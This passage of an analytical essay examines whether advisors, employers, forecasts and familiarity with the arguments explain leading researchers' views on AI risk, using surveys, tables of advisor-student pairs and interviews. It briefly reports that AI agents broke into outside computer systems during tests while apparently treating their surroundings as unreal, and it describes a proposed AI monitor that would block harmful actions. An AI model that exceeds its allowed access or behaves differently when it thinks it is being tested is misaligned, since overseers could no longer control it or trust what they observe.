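If a student convinces an advisor that AI is hard to control, the advisor's estimate of the risk rises by only two percentage points before ChatGPT, but by 36 points after it. Someone who looked for the student's influence in 2016 would have found almost none, even though it would matter a great deal seven years later.

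Bengio's "one plus one equals two" has the same structure. But he got the belief that control is hard from several sources. He credits Russell's book for it more specifically than he credits Krueger, and he reached his firm conclusion only after reading the safety research in 2023. He told Wiblin that he already knew neural networks were hard to control because of how they are made, which a deep learning expert could see without help. If Krueger had never come to Montreal, Bengio would probably still have reached the same view in 2023, perhaps a few months later than he did.

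So preparation fits Bengio's case best, with Krueger as one influence among several and probably not the largest. From what Hinton has said, the models and his own research are enough to explain his change of mind, although students could have influenced him in ways he didn't notice or mention. The two cases are also connected, because Bengio and Hinton have known each other for decades and Bengio was citing Hinton's argument within months. A warning from a peer may be more persuasive than one from a student, as seems to have happened with Paul Berg and the monkey virus.

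Both men also interpreted the new models through their own unfinished research. Bengio had been working on deliberate reasoning and Hinton on analog hardware, and each saw in the models an answer to a question he was already asking. Which evidence persuades an advisor may therefore depend on how they already think, regardless of what their students say.

A study could test these explanations on more people. ChatGPT reached every AI researcher at the same time, so the study could compare advisors who had supervised an openly worried student before November 2022 with similar advisors who had not. If students prepare their advisors, the two groups should have looked similar in 2021 and then diverged. Courville would be an interesting person to include because he supervised Krueger's doctorate, which normally takes longer than a master's degree.

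### Since 2023

Bengio has reorganised his career around AI risk. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, with $30 million, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Wiblin puts the total raised at about $35 million in his summary of the April 2026 interview.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Developers train today's language models to predict what a person would write next, then to produce answers that people reward. Bengio thinks the first step teaches models to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and the second teaches them to seek approval. He wants to train a system to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would distinguish established facts from reports that someone said something. If many people in the data wrote that the Earth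 is flat, the system should infer that they hold a false belief.

Like a weather model, such a system would have no goals of its own. Developers could first use it to check another AI's proposed actions and block any that seemed likely to cause harm. Later they could build an agent from it by asking it which action would probably achieve a user's goal safely. Readers of Wiblin's summary doubted that such a system could compete with those trained directly to act, and worried that reckless developers would ignore the system's warnings. Bengio accepts that technical safety isn't enough and also wants international agreements.

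The work has made him more hopeful. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. By April he thought a small group using AI to seize power was more likely than people accidentally losing control of it. He again attributed the change mainly to his own research, this time eight months of mathematics.

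Krueger doesn't share this optimism. Now a professor at the University of Montreal, he told the parliamentary committee that no existing technical approach is adequate and that more money won't solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute but left in early 2024, partly because he thought its research and testing weren't enough to deal with the danger. His own organisation, Evitable, campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence, and he has suggested ending the production of advanced AI chips. He and Bengio now agree about the danger but not about how much research can reduce it. Sutskever plans to address the same danger by building superintelligence himself.

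Hinton has mostly campaigned. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) introduces an interview in which he still warned of extinction, and notes his belief that AI may already be conscious. MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people, including Hinton and Bengio, about whether recent setbacks had changed their views. They remained committed to their warnings, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

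Unlike Krueger, Bengio's current students hear about the danger from their advisor. Bengio told Wiblin that many of them seem to agree with him but worry about their careers, families and salaries. He finds them more anxious about these things than his students were 10 or 15 years ago, when a doctorate in machine learning paid far less. They seem to have accepted his belief that AI could be catastrophic more readily than his conclusion that researchers should therefore change their work.

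## Does lineage predict where a leading researcher stands on AI risk?

Yann LeCun's views count against the idea that concern about AI risk passes down academic lineages. He was Hinton's postdoc and Bengio's colleague, yet in October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Bengio still took the opposite view in November (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

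LeCun has left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company he founded in Paris, and is a professor at New York University.

### LeCun's reasons

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun told the Google executive James Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks language models won't.

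A language model learns to predict the next word, and it can give each word a probability because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun doubts that this kind of training can teach a machine how the physical world works. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what happens next from the current state of the world and a possible action. A machine with a good one could try out many sequences of actions in advance and choose the one that reaches its goal.

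LeCun thinks a pure language model can't plan like this because it just produces one word after another. He grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search. He thinks human-level AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

This argument has become harder to defend as language models have improved. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, but he made an exception for mathematics and software, according to Park (2026) in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*. Earlier that year, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, which takes a fair amount of planning. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the test environments meant to contain the agents, as Constantin (2026) reports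 in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. Anthropic agreed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet. But it also judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

LeCun's other main argument is that people will stay in control even of machines smarter than they are. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika. He expects scientists to work with AI much as an advisor works with a doctoral student, suggesting a subject and waiting for something interesting to come back.

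The comparison only partly supports LeCun's view. He points out that doctoral students are supposed to become independent eventually, and that they sometimes redirect a project. Hinton's students did this with AlexNet, and it turned out well because they and Hinton had much the same goals. People who worry about AI doubt that a very capable machine would share its makers' goals. LeCun answers that people will build AI as a tool for their own use, but this assumes they will succeed in making it one.

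In Seoul, LeCun also said that progress happens gradually in many areas, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. Gradual progress would let engineers learn from early failures before they faced larger ones, as they did with aircraft, but only if the early failures were small and companies responded to them.

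Some of LeCun's statements seem to conflict. He told the Seoul audience that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. But in a May podcast episode, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he argued that these models are intrinsically unsafe. Both statements could be true if he means that language models are unreliable enough to cause harm but far too limited to take over the world.

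Bengio has said that he and LeCun disagree less than people think. *AI's existential risks* (Owen, 2024) reports him as saying that both men accept that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They differ on how soon this might happen and on whether companies can contain the danger. LeCun's "zero concerns" two years later is hard to reconcile with this, unless he thinks the possibility is too small to worry about. He may think so, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post in which he put the probability below 1 per cent.

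### Sutton, Ng and Jordan

Richard Sutton also rejects the concern, but for different reasons from LeCun's. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. He thinks the most intelligent beings will then gain resources and power, so AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed today's humans. Many people who fear AI would accept most of these steps, but Sutton doesn't think the outcome has to be bad.

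In 2015, Andrew Ng compared the danger from AI to overpopulation on Mars, meaning that it was too distant to work on. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023, he replied that AI would help people deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should want AI to advance faster. This is a reasonable point about the harm delay could cause, but it doesn't address whether people could control the AI.

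Michael Jordan, who advised Ng, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in his interview with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). He thinks the idea does harm when it dominates public debate, though he doesn't consider it absurd. Jordan, now at Inria in Paris, studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon. Bengio, his former postdoc, therefore disagrees with an advisor as well as with LeCun.

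The table shows some direct training ties between researchers who have taken a public position. "Signed" refers to the 2023 extinction statement.

| Advisor | Advisor's position | Student or postdoc | Student or postdoc's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed | Yann LeCun | Dismisses the concern |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed | Ilya Sutskever | Signed |
| Michael Jordan | Dismisses the concern | Yoshua Bengio | Signed |
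| Michael Jordan | Dismisses the concern | Andrew Ng | Dismisses the concern |
| Andrew Ng | Dismisses the concern | Pieter Abbeel | Co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks |
| Andrew Barto | Signed | Richard Sutton | Dismisses the concern |
| Richard Sutton | Dismisses the concern | David Silver | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Ian Goodfellow | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Signed |

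Abbeel wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 21 others. Barto and Sutton wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

Four of the nine pairs agree. If training made no difference, we would expect between four and five to agree, given how many people in each column are on each side. But the pairs are made up of famous people with strong opinions, and a different choice would give a different result. Adding more of Russell's students, for example, would raise agreement. Still, the table shows that an advisor's view is a poor guide to a student's in some of the field's most prominent lineages.

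### Hinton's students and the extinction statement

Hinton's former doctoral students are a somewhat fairer test, because nobody chose them for their opinions on AI risk. Of the 38 on the University of Toronto's list, at least two signed the 2023 statement: Sutskever and Simon Osindero, who graduated in 2004 and was also advised by Peter Dayan. Others may have signed too, because the Center for AI Safety shows several hundred signatories and hides the rest behind a button.

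A signature is good evidence that a person endorsed the statement, since the Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or personal contact. We can't infer anything useful about a person's views from a missing signature, because they may not have heard about the statement in time, may dislike signing open letters or may have an employer who would object. Others may share the fear but reject the comparison with nuclear war. Some of Hinton's students had also left AI research long before 2023.

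A calculation with invented figures shows how little two signatures reveal. It assumes that only people who are concerned about AI risk sign.

| | Most are concerned, few of them sign | Few are concerned, half of them sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 38 who are concerned | 60% | 10% |
| Share of concerned people who sign | 10% | 50% |
| Expected number of signatures | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Share of non-signers who are concerned | 57% | 5% |

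Two signatures fit both cases about equally well. In the first, most of the people who didn't sign are concerned anyway.

We can't tell whether two out of 38 is a lot without knowing what share of similar researchers signed. The best available comparison is with the University of Toronto, where nine AI researchers other than Hinton appear among the displayed names, none of them on his list of former students. This comparison is rough because we don't know how many AI researchers the university had, so we can't calculate a rate. But Hinton's old department and its neighbours supplied more signatures than his former students did, as we might expect if current colleagues mattered more than training.

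The differences between employers are much clearer. More than 60 of the displayed signatories gave Google DeepMind as their employer, nearly 30 gave OpenAI and about 15 gave Anthropic, then a small start-up. Only two gave Meta, although it employed hundreds of AI researchers. The heads of the first three companies had signed, but the Center for AI Safety noted when it announced the statement that no leaders from Meta had. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that LeCun, who then worked at Meta, was also absent.

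An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that the boss has already signed, so these figures may reflect who felt free to sign more than who was worried. Both of the Hinton students who appear, Sutskever and Osindero, worked at companies whose chief executives had signed.

The most prominent later statement, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among the first signatories (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

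The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is less suitable for a count of Hinton's students. Most of its 71,390 signatures are from members of the public, so a match with a name such as Andrew Brown, one of the 38, could easily be a different person. It also goes further than the 2023 statement. Someone could sincerely fear extinction and still think a ban would fail or leave the technology to less careful developers.

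### What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents state their views directly and can include people who never sign anything. Field surveyed 111 people with research experience or postgraduate training in AI, most of them academics. He asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

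Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, advanced AI is an agent that people may not be able to control. People who expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. But Field included correlations as low as 0.25, so many people must have held a mixture of these views.

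About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is therefore a fairly weak commitment, and many who agree may not expect a catastrophe.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way. A system designing a drug and one managing a warehouse would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well and 63 per cent had at most heard the name, though Field's summary gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Even so, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI will develop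 drives for self-preservation and control, so many had reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term.

The table gives average answers from Field's survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
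| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

LeCun's doubts about current methods were common in this group, where only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce AGI. His confidence that people will stay in control was less typical, as only 35 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI systems off.

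The groups differ greatly, but they are small, and the averages in the first column are all consistent with a group of just seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a much larger survey, of thousands of people who had written AI papers. According to Field, about 40 per cent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. Serious concern was therefore common well beyond the lineages of Hinton, Bengio and Russell, though the figure may have changed because AI has advanced so much since then.

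Field recorded people's jobs and experience but not who had trained them. He also collected no personal information, so nobody can look up the respondents' advisors. Asking for the advisor's name wouldn't have helped much, because 111 people from across the field would include very few who shared an advisor. To measure how much an advisor matters, researchers would have to survey whole laboratories and check whether people with the same advisor agree more than people from different but similar laboratories do.

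### Speed of progress

People who expect powerful AI soon tend to worry more. In Field's survey, whether people agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about was closely related to their other beliefs about risk. Bengio's concern also rose sharply when he came to expect powerful AI sooner.

But researchers' worry doesn't depend only on how soon they expect powerful AI. Sutton expects superintelligence and is calm about it. In the interviews that Obsolete described in late 2025, most of the worried researchers said their forecasts had lengthened slightly over the past year, but none had stopped worrying. Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". These changes in forecasts were small, though, so the researchers might still relax if they came to believe that powerful AI was a century away.

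Forecasts have also changed much faster than lineages can. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the same interviewer that most people in AI used to expect AGI in many decades, and now expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20 years. Nobody's advisor changed during that time, so lineage can't explain the shift, although it might affect who changes their mind first.

Forecasts and beliefs about control have an unfair advantage over lineage as predictors, because they are part of the reasoning that leads to concern. If someone expects powerful AI soon and thinks people will lose control of it, we already know most of what they think about the risk. We still don't know how they came to hold those beliefs, and an advisor could have influenced either one.

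### Familiarity with the arguments

Field found that people who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

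Worry could also be what leads people to read about the subject. Safety researchers in the sample strengthen the correlation too, because they both know the terms and worry about the risks. Even so, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

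Field tested more directly whether reading changes people's views by giving each person one of four short texts at random. One was by Russell, two others warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. People found Russell's the most convincing, but Field could not show that any of the texts changed their views. This is only weak evidence that arguments don't change views, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey and the reading took less than five minutes, while a student may hear an advisor's arguments for five years.

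Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk, or with the people who make them, can't explain why the leaders disagree. Sutton had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky before he rejected their arguments, and LeCun has known Hinton and Bengio for decades.

### Employers and allies

Each side accuses the other of having a stake in its conclusions. Bengio worries that industry executives such as LeCun may play down the risk, according to Owen. LeCun says that AI company bosses "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", Fortune (2026) reported in May. He was talking about predictions of mass unemployment, but people often make the same charge about predictions of extinction.

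LeCun's move is a small test of the first accusation. He dismissed the risk while at Meta and still dismisses it after leaving, so loyalty to Meta can't be the whole explanation. His new company gives him a commercial reason to say that language models are a dead end, although he argued this before he founded it. Hinton, by contrast, started to warn the public only when he left Google, so a job may affect what people say more than what they believe.

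The two sides also have different allies. LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic", according to Constantin. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio went public with his concern about two years before LawZero existed, so in his case the concern led to the funding.

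Jordan thinks surroundings matter a lot. He told Cerf that young people at AI companies talk about extinction because such conversations are common in Silicon Valley and Berkeley. He may be right about many of them, but he spent much of his own career at Berkeley, where Russell and Steinhardt have their research groups, without coming to share their concern.

### Career stage

Jordan also describes the worried employees as naive 25-year-olds who have never built real products. Youth and inexperience can't explain the concern of Hinton, who is older than Jordan, or of Barto, who had retired when he signed the extinction statement. LeCun, Sutton and Jordan are senior too, so seniority doesn't seem to make people consistently more or less worried.

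Career stage may affect whether researchers act on their views. Hinton and Bengio were secure enough to act on theirs, but their students still have careers to build. A study that measured concern by who signs statements or changes research subject could miss students who had adopted their advisor's view but weren't yet secure enough to act on it.
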